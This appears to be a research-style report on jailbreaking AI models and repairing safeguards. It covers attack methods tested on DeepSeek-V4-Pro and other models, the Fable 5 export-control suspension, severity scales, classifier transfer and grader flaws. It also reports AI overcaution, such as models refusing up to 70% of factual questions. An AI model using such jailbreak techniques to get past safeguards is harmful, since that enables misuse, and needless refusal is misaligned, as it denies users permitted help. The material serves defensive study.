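Mythos Preview responded safely to 97.84% of harmful requests, compared with 99.27% for Opus 4.6. If harmful and benign requests counted equally, Opus 4.6 would lead 99.28 to 98.89. Mythos Preview would lead only if harmful requests made up less than about 31% of the score. One badly calibrated subject can account for most of a model's errors. Almost all of the gap on harmful requests came from questions about illegal and controlled substances, a category Anthropic had just added. Mythos Preview failed on more than a quarter of those questions, while Opus 4.6 failed on fewer than 5%.

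Later Claude models show a similar pattern. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely over-refused, but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent models. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without its production safeguards, the model helped with benign and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious tasks least often. These results look more like greater leniency than a better ability to tell harmful requests from benign ones.

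OpenAI defines false refusal more broadly than Anthropic does. The tests in its September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra cover refusals of legitimate requests and excessive or needlessly judgmental caveats. An answer that gives the user everything they asked for but adds a lecture could count against the model in OpenAI's test and pass under Anthropic's definition. For harmful requests, OpenAI reports a safe completion rate, which counts any response its policy allows, including a partial answer.

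By these measures, OpenAI found that Astra responded more safely to harmful requests and more helpfully to legitimate ones than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 did. Improvement on both is better evidence of accuracy than a lower refusal rate alone. However, as in its jailbreak tests, OpenAI excluded the production classifiers, so the results don't count any refusals they cause.

A model's refusal rate can depend on which safeguards are switched on. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside assessment of several versions of OpenAI's next flagship model. An early version with the biology classifiers turned off rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening, while every version with full production safeguards refused them. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test even without the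 classifiers.

A perfect score on those requests could mean that the updated model recognises them accurately, or that it now refuses anything similar. Testers could find out which by asking the old and new versions harmless questions about screening, such as those a DNA supplier's safety staff might ask.

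## Responding to new jailbreaks and updating the safeguards

SecureBio found the gap in GPT-6.2 Astra before release, when OpenAI could still change the model without disrupting customers. Other jailbreaks are discovered only after millions of people are using a system. The developer then has to close the gap quickly, and a rushed fix can block harmless requests that resemble the jailbreak.

### The repair cycle

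A full repair has eight steps:

1. The developer learns of a possible jailbreak from a researcher, a government tester, a public post or its own monitoring.
2. Its staff reproduce the jailbreak to confirm that it works and find out which safeguards it got past.
3. They rate its severity, which determines how urgently they respond.
4. They generate variants, so that the repair covers the technique and not just the reported prompt.
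5. They retrain a classifier, the main model or both.
6. They test the repaired system on harmless requests to look for new false refusals, and on old jailbreaks to make sure none has started working again.
7. They release the update.
8. They watch for new versions of the attack and for complaints from users.

Sometimes a developer has to act before finishing the cycle. Anthropic says that for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks, it will start putting temporary measures in place as soon as it confirms the severity. In June 2026 it also announced a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

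A fast repair does little good if the developer learns of the jailbreak late:

*Harmful uses before the repair = uses per day × (days to notice + days to repair)*

Suppose attackers use a jailbreak 20 times a day, and the developer takes 30 days to notice it and four more to repair it. By then they have used it 680 times. Halving the repair time would prevent 40 of those uses, while halving the time to notice would prevent 300. Anthropic says that keeping 30 days of customer data for Fable 5 helps it study and counter jailbreaks, and that it accepted real downsides with customers to do so.

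### Blocking a whole technique from one example

If a developer blocks only the exact prompt in a report, an attacker can change a few words and try again. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested whether a developer could block an entire technique after seeing only a few examples of it. They proposed this because attackers had publicly broken some of the best fixed defences within hours of release. Computer vision researchers had also made limited progress in a decade of trying to build systems that no one could fool with altered images.

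The researchers started with six known types of jailbreak, including coded requests, conversations that drift towards a harmful topic, and prompts that hide a request inside another task. They gave a language model a successful example of each type and had it produce similar attacks on other harmful topics, a process they called jailbreak proliferation. They ran this process 1,000 times for each type.

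They then compared five ways of using the variants to protect three models, GPT-4o and two smaller open ones. Fine-tuning Llama Guard 2, a classifier that checks each prompt before the main model answers, worked best. After the researchers had seen one example of each type of attack, this cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on new prompts of the same kind and by 93.6% on modified versions that weren't in the training data, such as requests in a different code.

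A simpler method had a language model write rules that searched prompts for telltale text patterns. The rules also worked well on familiar attacks, reducing their success more than 15-fold after one example, but they did much worse on modified versions, which may not contain the same text.

When the researchers trained the fine-tuned classifier on the original examples alone, about 12% of attacks succeeded on average across the familiar and modified sets. Training it with the full set of variants lowered that to about 1.3%. Using a more capable model to write the variants also helped, though the improvement wasn't steady.

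To check for false refusals, Peng and colleagues ran the repaired systems on a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, after filtering out inappropriate content. The fine-tuned classifier refused only slightly more of them than before. They had set its threshold to keep the refusal rate steady, so fewer attacks succeeded because the classifier recognised jailbreaks better, not because it refused more readily. But they had also trained it on harmless prompts from the same collection, which probably made it look more accurate than it would be elsewhere. Ordinary conversations are also an easy test, because a repair aimed at coded requests is more likely to affect people who write about ciphers, and a general sample will include few of them.

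The researchers assumed that a developer could recognise a successful jailbreak by checking answers it had already sent. They also chose the modified attacks in advance, whereas a real attacker would study the repaired system. They acknowledge that attackers who know how the repairs work might design new techniques to get around them.

Anthropic applied a similar idea before release in Constitutional Classifiers, published a few months later, by rewriting training examples in the style of known jailbreaks. Repairs can still fall short against experts, and new techniques are much harder to block than ones the developer has seen. AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 while OpenAI worked to block the earlier ones.

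Peng and colleagues expect rapid repair to work best when each failure does little harm, or when an attacker has to keep using the jailbroken model for a long time. A weapons project that takes months, for example, gives the developer many chances to notice the jailbreak. If a single answer can cause serious harm, a repair the next day comes too late, so the developer needs safeguards that work the first time.

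### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It also released Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, but only to a small number of partners for defensive security work. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards.

Within days, the US government learned of a report in which Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. On the evening of June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

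The government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. By its account, officials had heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had extracted information useful for cyberattacks. The administration described the source as a "highly credible trusted partner". CNAS says the Commerce Department issued the directive after Anthropic didn't immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model.

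Anthropic described the events differently. It said the directive gave no details of the security concern, and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular program and fix any flaws, which defenders do every day. The flaws in the demonstration Anthropic reviewed were minor and already known.

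The government had some reason to worry about even a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Since Fable 5 is the same model with stricter safeguards, a jailbreak could in principle expose the same abilities.

Anthropic's main reply was that attackers could get the same help elsewhere. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration exploit. The company argued that if governments recalled models over jailbreaks this narrow, they would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers.

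The tests are good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers little new help. They provide less evidence about the technique itself, which might also have worked on harder flaws that only Fable 5 could find. Anthropic says the technique didn't expose any abilities unique to Mythos. An outside body would have to try the technique and its variants on a range of targets to check such a claim. CNAS recommends that the government reproduce each reported jailbreak, test variants of it and try it on other companies' models.

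Anthropic considered the gap minor but trained a new classifier to fix it. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and sends those requests to Opus 4.8. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, the model may give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

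The 99% figure applies to the technique in the report. Modified versions may get through more often, as they did in Peng and colleagues' experiments.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. If Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, the change wasn't worth making on security grounds alone, because programmers lost some of Fable 5's help and attackers could still get what it blocked from other models.

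The repair helped end the suspension. On June 26 the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick noted that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and address them. Anthropic also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to share its repairs so officials could test them independently.

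### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to decide how serious the Amazon finding was. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (no real severity), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. If each step made a jailbreak four times as serious, for example, one critical jailbreak would be as serious as 64 low ones.

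An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability gain** | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Public tools or weaker models can do the same | It significantly speeds up even experts |
| **Breadth** | How many different attacks the technique works for | It works on a single software flaw | It works on many targets or types of attack |
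| **Ease of weaponization** | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| **Discoverability** | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

Capability gain depends on how much the model helps with hacking, while ease of weaponization depends on how much skill with language models a person needs to use the jailbreak. A jailbreak can be high on one and low on the other. Unreliable answers reduce the capability gain because an attacker needs expertise to tell which ones work.

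If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores, and the total sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise the level if the scores understate the danger, but they can't lower it. They might do so if:

- the jailbreak has revealed an unknown, critical flaw in widely used software
- the developer has no quick way to repair it
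- attackers could combine it with another jailbreak that still works

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a component that many programs used to keep logs. When it became public in December 2021, attackers could use it to run their own code on other people's servers. If someone had jailbroken a model to find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, the rating would be serious. A jailbreak used to find the same flaw today would rate CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects it and the attacker would gain nothing.

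The Amazon finding would probably be rated CJS-0 under this rule, as long as weaker models really could do everything in the report. Someone still has to establish that, and in June the company whose model was under suspicion ran the comparison itself. A rating can also change from month to month, falling as other tools catch up or rising if someone publishes a technique that had been secret.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's proposed scale with three systems that security teams use for ordinary software flaws. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates how severe a flaw is, another system estimates how likely attackers are to use it, and the third helps a team decide what to do about it. Anthropic's scale combines severity and likelihood in one total, so a jailbreak that gives a small gain but is public and easy to use could get the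 same total as one that gives a large gain but is very hard to find. A developer might want to handle those two cases differently, so the separate scores are useful as well as the final level.

CNAS proposes its own four axes. Three broadly match Anthropic's: how many kinds of request the jailbreak works for, how dangerous the resulting help is, and how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique. The fourth, depth, has no direct equivalent on Anthropic's scale. A jailbreak is deeper if it still works over a long conversation, and deeper still if it works while the model carries out a long task by itself. CNAS also counts a jailbreak as broader if it works in several fields, such as hacking and biology, whereas Anthropic's scale covers only cybersecurity.

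The two proposals also differ on who decides. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run the assessment and the government to base its response on the result. The response could range from having the developer patch the jailbreak to cutting off public access. It could also include protecting likely targets, for example by helping power companies secure their networks if a jailbreak has made attacks on them easier.

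For now, developers mostly make these decisions themselves. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, an AI Frontiers article co-written by FAR.AI's leader, Adam Gleave, describes developers who listen to FAR.AI's reports but dispute the severity, set their own timetable for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act. A common severity scale would leave less room for dispute, but it would not by itself require a company to fix anything by a certain date.

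In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed an industry-wide system for rating jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system resembles CVSS and that its criteria include capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These closely match three of Anthropic's axes. Companies are more likely to adopt a scale from an industry group than one that a competitor drafted during a dispute over its own product.

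### Why safeguards go out of date

A repair can stop working even if no one finds a flaw in it, because models and their uses change. A more capable model can make an old gap more dangerous. The same technique might get textbook facts from one model and expert advice from its successor, which increases the technique's capability gain. New abilities can also fall outside the existing rules and training examples.

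New uses put different demands on the same safeguards. In a chat, a false refusal spoils one answer. An agent, meaning a model that carries out a long task by itself, may take hundreds of steps, and an interruption at any of them can stop the work. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of steps, and each step is independent. The chance that it interrupts a 500-step task is:

*1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%*

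A threshold that is barely noticeable in conversation could make an agent unusable for long jobs. The same compounding can also work against attackers. A jailbreak that gets past the safeguards 98% of the time at each step has only about a 13% chance of getting through 100 steps without a block. But an attacker can often rephrase the blocked step and continue, so even an unreliable jailbreak may be enough to complete a long task.

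Attackers can also adapt jailbreaks from chats to agents. CNAS reports that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, so this one presumably worked on a narrower range of requests. If developers test a fix only in conversations, they may not notice that the jailbreak still works in agent tasks, where it could do the most damage.

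New attack methods can weaken defences that have held up for months. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack from AISI in February 2026, improves based on a system's responses and needs no access to its internal workings. CNAS says it has made jailbreaks easier to find, and points out that AISI broke GPT-5.5 within six hours that April. The GPT-5.5 result is weak evidence for such a broad claim, because AISI had already found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and its testers may not have used the new method on GPT-5.5.

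A new model can also have the same weakness as older ones. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) describes FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model refused every plain request for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism, but three kinds of jailbreak attack succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every subject.

| Type of attack | Attacker's time | Success rate |
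|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model | About 15 minutes | 100% |
| False claim of authority | About 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Text planted at the start of the model's answer | About 150 minutes | 99.6% |

Someone had shared the public jailbreak on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked on the new model without changes. The planted text exploited the dependence on an answer's first few words that Qi and colleagues had described in 2024. Under attack, the model kept almost all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

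DeepSeek could have found the first of these problems by running known jailbreaks on the new model before release. The perfect score on plain requests would not have revealed it. Once DeepSeek had published the weights, it could no longer repair the copies people had downloaded. Struppek and colleagues point out that attackers can then reuse a working jailbreak indefinitely. However, the researchers ran their attacks through DeepSeek's own online service, which the company still controls and could protect with a classifier.

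### Whether repairs make attacks harder

Some people think defenders can't win this cycle because attackers will find a new jailbreak each time one is fixed. CNAS gives a technical reason to expect this. A safeguard learns from examples where to divide allowed requests from blocked ones, so it only approximates the right boundary. Better training data improves the approximation, but some harmful requests will always fall on the wrong side. AISI's repeated success against GPT-5.6 and the low but persistent success rates that Gray Swan measured on models released in November 2026 both fit this view.

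Developers who defend patching don't claim it will stop every jailbreak. Anthropic says it aims to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to find, and to shut down successful ones quickly. There is good evidence that safeguards can raise the cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the most expensive model to break cost more than 100 times as much as the cheapest. That difference reflects each company's whole set of defences, so it doesn't show how much patching contributed.

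The benefit of a quick repair depends on how hard the next jailbreak is to find. An attacker who wants continuous access has to spend, on average:

*Search time per day of access = time to find a jailbreak ÷ days until the developer repairs it*

The table uses the 10 minutes and seven hours that AISI's experts needed in its two biology tests. The repair times are invented.

| Time to find each jailbreak | Repaired after 60 days | Repaired after 2 days |
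|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10 seconds a day | 5 minutes a day |
| 7 hours | 7 minutes a day | 3.5 hours a day |

Fast repairs barely slow an attacker who can find a new jailbreak in 10 minutes, and strong safeguards help almost as little if a developer leaves each jailbreak working for two months. When a developer combines the two, an expert has to do nearly half a day's work every day to keep continuous access. This calculation assumes that the developer notices each jailbreak. An attacker who uses a jailbreak sparingly and never shares it may keep it much longer, and the extra hours may make little difference to one who automates the search.

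A repair that covers variants of an attack can also make later attacks harder to find, because the attacker then needs a new technique. Peng and colleagues' results support this for the six techniques they studied. If a repair covers only the reported prompt, the attacker may find another that works within a few minutes.

Repairs to the safeguards also cause some harmless requests to be refused. If each repair added 0.02 percentage points to the false refusal rate, and no two repairs affected the same requests, 25 repairs would add half a percentage point. That is ten times the share of traffic that Anthropic's newest Constitutional Classifiers flagged in testing. A developer can avoid this build-up by revising old repairs with better training data, or by removing those that no longer protect anyone.

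Anthropic has since relaxed the rule that the Amazon researchers got around, and Fable 5.1 is now allowed to search source code for flaws. Programmers can now simply ask for most of what the researchers needed a jailbreak to get in June.

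## Why a defence that works at one lab may not work at another

Other labs can copy the written rules and design of a successful defence fairly easily, but they often have to rebuild its trained components, because these suit only the model, policy and users they were built for.

### Which parts another lab can reuse

| Part of the defence | What another lab can reuse | What it has to do itself |
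|---|---|---|
| **Written rules** | The text, as a first draft | Adapt them to its own products and customers |
| **Recipe for training data** | The steps for turning rules into examples | Generate the examples and check them |
| **System design** | The arrangement, such as a cheap check followed by a slower one | Choose the models and measure the cost |
| **Text classifier** | The trained classifier, if its developer releases it | Test it, and retrain it if the rules differ |
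| **Probe** | The training method | Train a new one on its own model |
| **Threshold** | The reasoning behind it | Set it using its own traffic |

System designs have already spread across labs. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all described systems that monitor a model's internal activity and run a second check on suspicious exchanges.

The probes themselves are much harder to move to another model. A probe's weights fit only one model's activations. In another model, the number in the same position carries different information, and the list of activations may be longer or shorter. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that located the internal patterns behind refusal separately in each model. In a few experiments, researchers have translated those patterns mathematically from one model to another.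 To translate a competitor's probe this way, a lab would probably need activations from both models, which competitors have little reason to share.

A classifier that reads only text can run alongside any company's model, but it still applies the rules it was trained on. For example, Anthropic's August 2026 biology classifier sends virology questions to a weaker model, while a lab whose customers include vaccine developers might want to answer many of them. That lab would also have a reason to block less if it had no suitable weaker model to use instead.

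### The same classifier on different traffic

Even a lab that copies a classifier exactly may get a very different false refusal rate. Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks 3% of harmless biology questions and 0.02% of other harmless requests. Its overall rate depends on how much of the harmless traffic is about biology:

*False refusal rate = biology share × 3% + other share × 0.02%*

| | Lab A: 1% biology | Lab B: 10% biology |
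|---|---|---|
| Contribution from biology questions | 0.030% | 0.300% |
| Contribution from other requests | 0.020% | 0.018% |
| **False refusal rate** | **About 0.05%** | **About 0.32%** |

The same classifier wrongly blocks about 500 of every million harmless requests at Lab A and about 3,200 at Lab B, although it treats each question identically at both. Someone who compared the two published rates might conclude that Lab B had a much worse classifier.

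Lab B could match Lab A's overall false refusal rate by raising its threshold for biology questions, but it would then miss more harmful requests. It would have to cut the share of harmless biology questions it blocks from 3% to about 0.32%. Suppose the classifier's scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for harmless biology questions and 4 for harmful ones. The threshold would have to rise from 1.88 to 2.73, which would increase the share of harmful biology requests the classifier misses from 1.7% to about 10%.

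If Lab A published a separate rate for each subject, Lab B could estimate its own overall rate before installing the classifier. The estimate could still be wrong if Lab A's biology questions came mostly from students and Lab B's mostly from professional virologists, whose harmless questions look more like dangerous ones.

### Classifiers released for others to use

Some companies publish trained classifiers that anyone can download, which lets outsiders test how well they work under other people's rules.

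Meta's Llama Guard models sort conversations into fixed categories of harm. *GSPR* (2025) reports that Llama Guard 3 covers 14 predefined safety policies. A business with different rules can't simply edit those categories. Traditional classifiers learn a policy from thousands of labelled examples, so a new policy usually means retraining, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*.

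An image classifier trained on one policy can fail badly on others. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) describes training classifiers on one of five policies and testing them on all five. One classifier, trained on a policy at the extreme end of the range, labelled everything safe and scored 0% on the other four. Text classifiers also learn a particular policy from examples, though they may not fail in the same way.

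OpenAI designed gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, to avoid this problem. A developer gives it a written policy along with the content, and the model reasons about whether the content breaks the policy. The developer can change the policy by editing the text.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which each model applied several policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if the model got every policy right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the general model it came from and 43.2% for the much larger GPT-5. OpenAI's unreleased internal version scored 52.2%.

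On two public datasets, the released model scored within about two percentage points of the internal one. These results are weak evidence of how the released model handles another organisation's policy, because OpenAI used its own policies for one dataset and a short prompt adapted from them for the other. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) also names both datasets as examples of inconsistent labelling that makes scores unreliable.

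In a harder test, *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) paired 1,000 conversations with 3,000 policies on subjects such as fraud, privacy and academic integrity, and had models identify every rule that each conversation broke. The policies had three levels of difficulty. The easiest contained independent rules. The next level added exceptions and conditions, so that one rule could change the effect of another. The hardest expressed such rules in invented terms defined in the policy.

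| Conversations with every broken rule correctly identified | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |

The scoring makes the classifier look worse than it might in practice. The easiest policies averaged 16 rules, so a model that judged each rule correctly 94% of the time and made independent errors would get the whole set right only about 37% of the time. A real safeguard often only has to decide whether to block a conversation. The invented terms are also an extreme test of unfamiliar rules.

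The drop from 38.6% to 2.0% is more worrying, because real policies are full of exceptions. Anthropic's cyber rules, for example, treat the same task differently depending on whether the user has passed a check. The researchers recovered most of the lost accuracy by organising the relevant parts of the policy and giving the classifier one rule at a time. This suggests that the classifier can interpret many rules but struggles to combine them. Checking rules separately takes more computation, since a policy at the middle level averages 29 of them.

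OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Gpt-oss-safeguard can take too much time and computing power to check everything on a large platform, so OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose what its internal version examines. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the released model to developers who have too few examples to train their own classifier, or who care more about getting an explanation than a fast decision.

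### Why published results are hard to compare

Published attack success rates may be a poor guide for a lab deciding which defence to copy. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparisons of these rates often don't support the conclusions people draw from them.

Tests may define harm differently. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests that Chu and colleagues had used to compare jailbreaks. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered, seven were borderline and two were fine. A model that correctly answers the harmless requests gets a worse security score.

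The choice of grader can change the results even more. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight kinds of attack on three small open models. Translating requests into less common languages ranked first, with a 96.0% success rate, when the grader only searched for refusal phrases, but last, at 2.7%, when another AI model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. The researchers reviewed 50 of the final answers from one model, and 31 were just the request translated back into English.

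Using the same grader for every model doesn't fully solve the problem, because it may make different mistakes on each. If α is the true attack success rate, the measured rate is:

*Measured rate = α × share of successes detected + (1 − α) × share of failures wrongly counted as successes*

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on two systems and the grader is 80% accurate on both. On the first system, the grader detects 76% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of failed ones as successes, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the second, it detects 90% and wrongly counts 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. They therefore recommend reporting a grader's accuracy separately for each system.

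The number of attempts attackers can make also varies. In one published comparison, a new attack succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%. The new attack used the most promising of 392 answers to each request, while the older one got a single answer. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues then sent harmful requests without a jailbreak to the smallest Llama 2 chat model, 50 times each, with a setting that made its answers highly random. The model gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. Some elaborate jailbreaks may therefore succeed mainly because they make many attempts. *Fair ASR* (2026) points out that sharing test questions and graders doesn't make comparisons between attacks fair, because many evaluations still let each attack keep its original number of attempts.

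Companies also test different products. OpenAI's published jailbreak tests leave out the production classifiers, while FAR.AI's leaderboard includes them. A weak model protected by a strong classifier would do badly in the first kind of test and well in the second.

Many of the most useful tests are also private, so outsiders can't run them on a competitor's model. Companies can partly solve this by running their private tests on each other's models.

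### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their findings that August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models, so the results mostly reflect the models' own training rather than the protection customers had.

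OpenAI's main jailbreak test used 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguised versions. The score reflected how each model handled the most harmful tenth of the attempts. The four reasoning models (o3, o4-mini and the two Claude models) resisted most attacks, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were easier to jailbreak. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini.

When OpenAI's staff reviewed the answers by hand, they concluded that grading errors explained most of that gap. The automated grader recognised blunt refusals but often penalised answers that redirected the user to something safe, and Claude gave more of those answers. In one example, a landlord wanted help hiding discrimination against tenants. Sonnet 4 refused and passed, but the grader failed Opus 4 for explaining how to screen tenants fairly and legally.

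In another test, each model played a maths tutor who had to guide students without giving away the answer, while users tried to talk it into revealing it. Sonnet 4 with reasoning off did far better than Opus 4 with reasoning on, so reasoning doesn't always help. OpenAI's models also accept a separate layer of developer instructions, and using it raised o3's score above 98%. OpenAI left this layer out of the main comparison because Claude had no equivalent. That made the test more even but understated how well o3 could do in a real product.

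The refusal results came from tests of factual accuracy, in which the models couldn't search the web. The Claude models refused as many as 70% of the questions, mostly because they were unsure of the answer. OpenAI's reasoning models refused far less often and made more factual errors. Some refusals looked overcautious. For example, Sonnet 4 declined on privacy grounds to say where an Indian YouTuber had married, although Opus 4 answered. But OpenAI's tests didn't measure how often the models refused harmless questions that sound dangerous, so the results don't show which company's safeguards were more accurate.

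Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that o3 also behaved most robustly in Anthropic's tests, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. Yet o4-mini had done well in OpenAI's main jailbreak test, so how safe it looked depended on the test.

Both companies warned against reading too much into the results. OpenAI said it wasn't aiming for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, because each company knew its own models better and had different access to them. Its staff had also developed some of the tests by looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's models, so replaying those conversations on Claude could miss weaknesses that only Claude had. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* quotes Anthropic's caution that its tests simulated difficult,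 high-stakes situations "rather than ordinary use cases". Anthropic added that no single team could think of every useful test, which is a good reason for companies to exchange them.

The two companies called the exercise a pilot, and OpenAI said more standardised tools would make future rounds easier. All six models are now old, but the exercise is still useful as evidence about measurement, because even two cooperating labs with access to the answers had trouble telling real differences from grading errors.

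### When a jailbreak works on more than one model

The evidence shows that a jailbreak that works on one lab's model sometimes works on another's. A warning from one lab can therefore help other labs find holes in their own defences, but it doesn't mean that they all have the same weakness.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, applied 33 kinds of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests and tested the resulting prompts on 20 open models. They found that a jailbreak that worked on one model was more likely to work on another if it worked strongly on the first and if the two models processed text in similar ways.

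To measure similarity, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and listed, for each one, the 100 other prompts that produced the most similar internal activity. They then compared the two models' lists:

*Similarity = pairs of prompts on both models' lists ÷ pairs on either model's list*

If two models' lists for every prompt shared 60 of their 100 entries, the similarity would be 60 shared entries ÷ 140 distinct ones, or about 43%. No highly similar pair had low transfer, though some dissimilar pairs also shared many jailbreaks. When the researchers trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless questions, the two became more similar and jailbreaks carried over more easily. This is evidence that similarity helps cause the transfer.

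A later version of the study, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), concludes that jailbreaks exploit features shared across models more than quirks of a single model. It also warns that weak graders make jailbreaks appear to transfer between models more often than they do.

Models that businesses build from the same base model are especially likely to share weaknesses. In *One Leak Away* (2025), researchers used the internal activity of a Llama 2 model to predict which jailbreaks would work on a fine-tuned version they hadn't studied, and were right about 75% of the time or more. A warning about one of these models therefore matters to everyone who has built on the same base model.

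Jailbreak attacks can transfer poorly from a small open model to a leading commercial one. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that attacks developed on a small model did little or nothing to increase harmful answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Chang and colleagues found that a jailbreak that works on one model may fail on another, even when both were built in the same way. They used small models that other researchers had pretrained, three on each of 25 collections of text. The three models in each set differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting weights and the order in which it receives the text. Chang and colleagues then safety-trained two copies of each model on the same examples in different orders, and tested the resulting 150 models on more than 3,000 jailbreak prompts.

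They called a jailbreak reliable if the model failed to refuse it at least nine times in ten.

| What the two models share | Correlation between the jailbreaks that work on them | Reliable jailbreaks that are also reliable on the other model |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same text, but different runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither the text nor the run | 0.779 | 58.7% |

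Repeating the pretraining caused most of the difference, and changing the text as well added little. Even when the researchers repeated one run with its original seed, the new models were only slightly more like the original than models from a different seed were. A lab that follows another's recipe exactly, or repeats its own, can therefore get a model with different weaknesses.

Random variation between runs can also mislead a lab that is choosing a recipe. The researchers compared pairs of text collections by how often jailbreaks worked. When they used only one model from each collection, 23.4% of comparisons gave the opposite result to averaging all six models from each.

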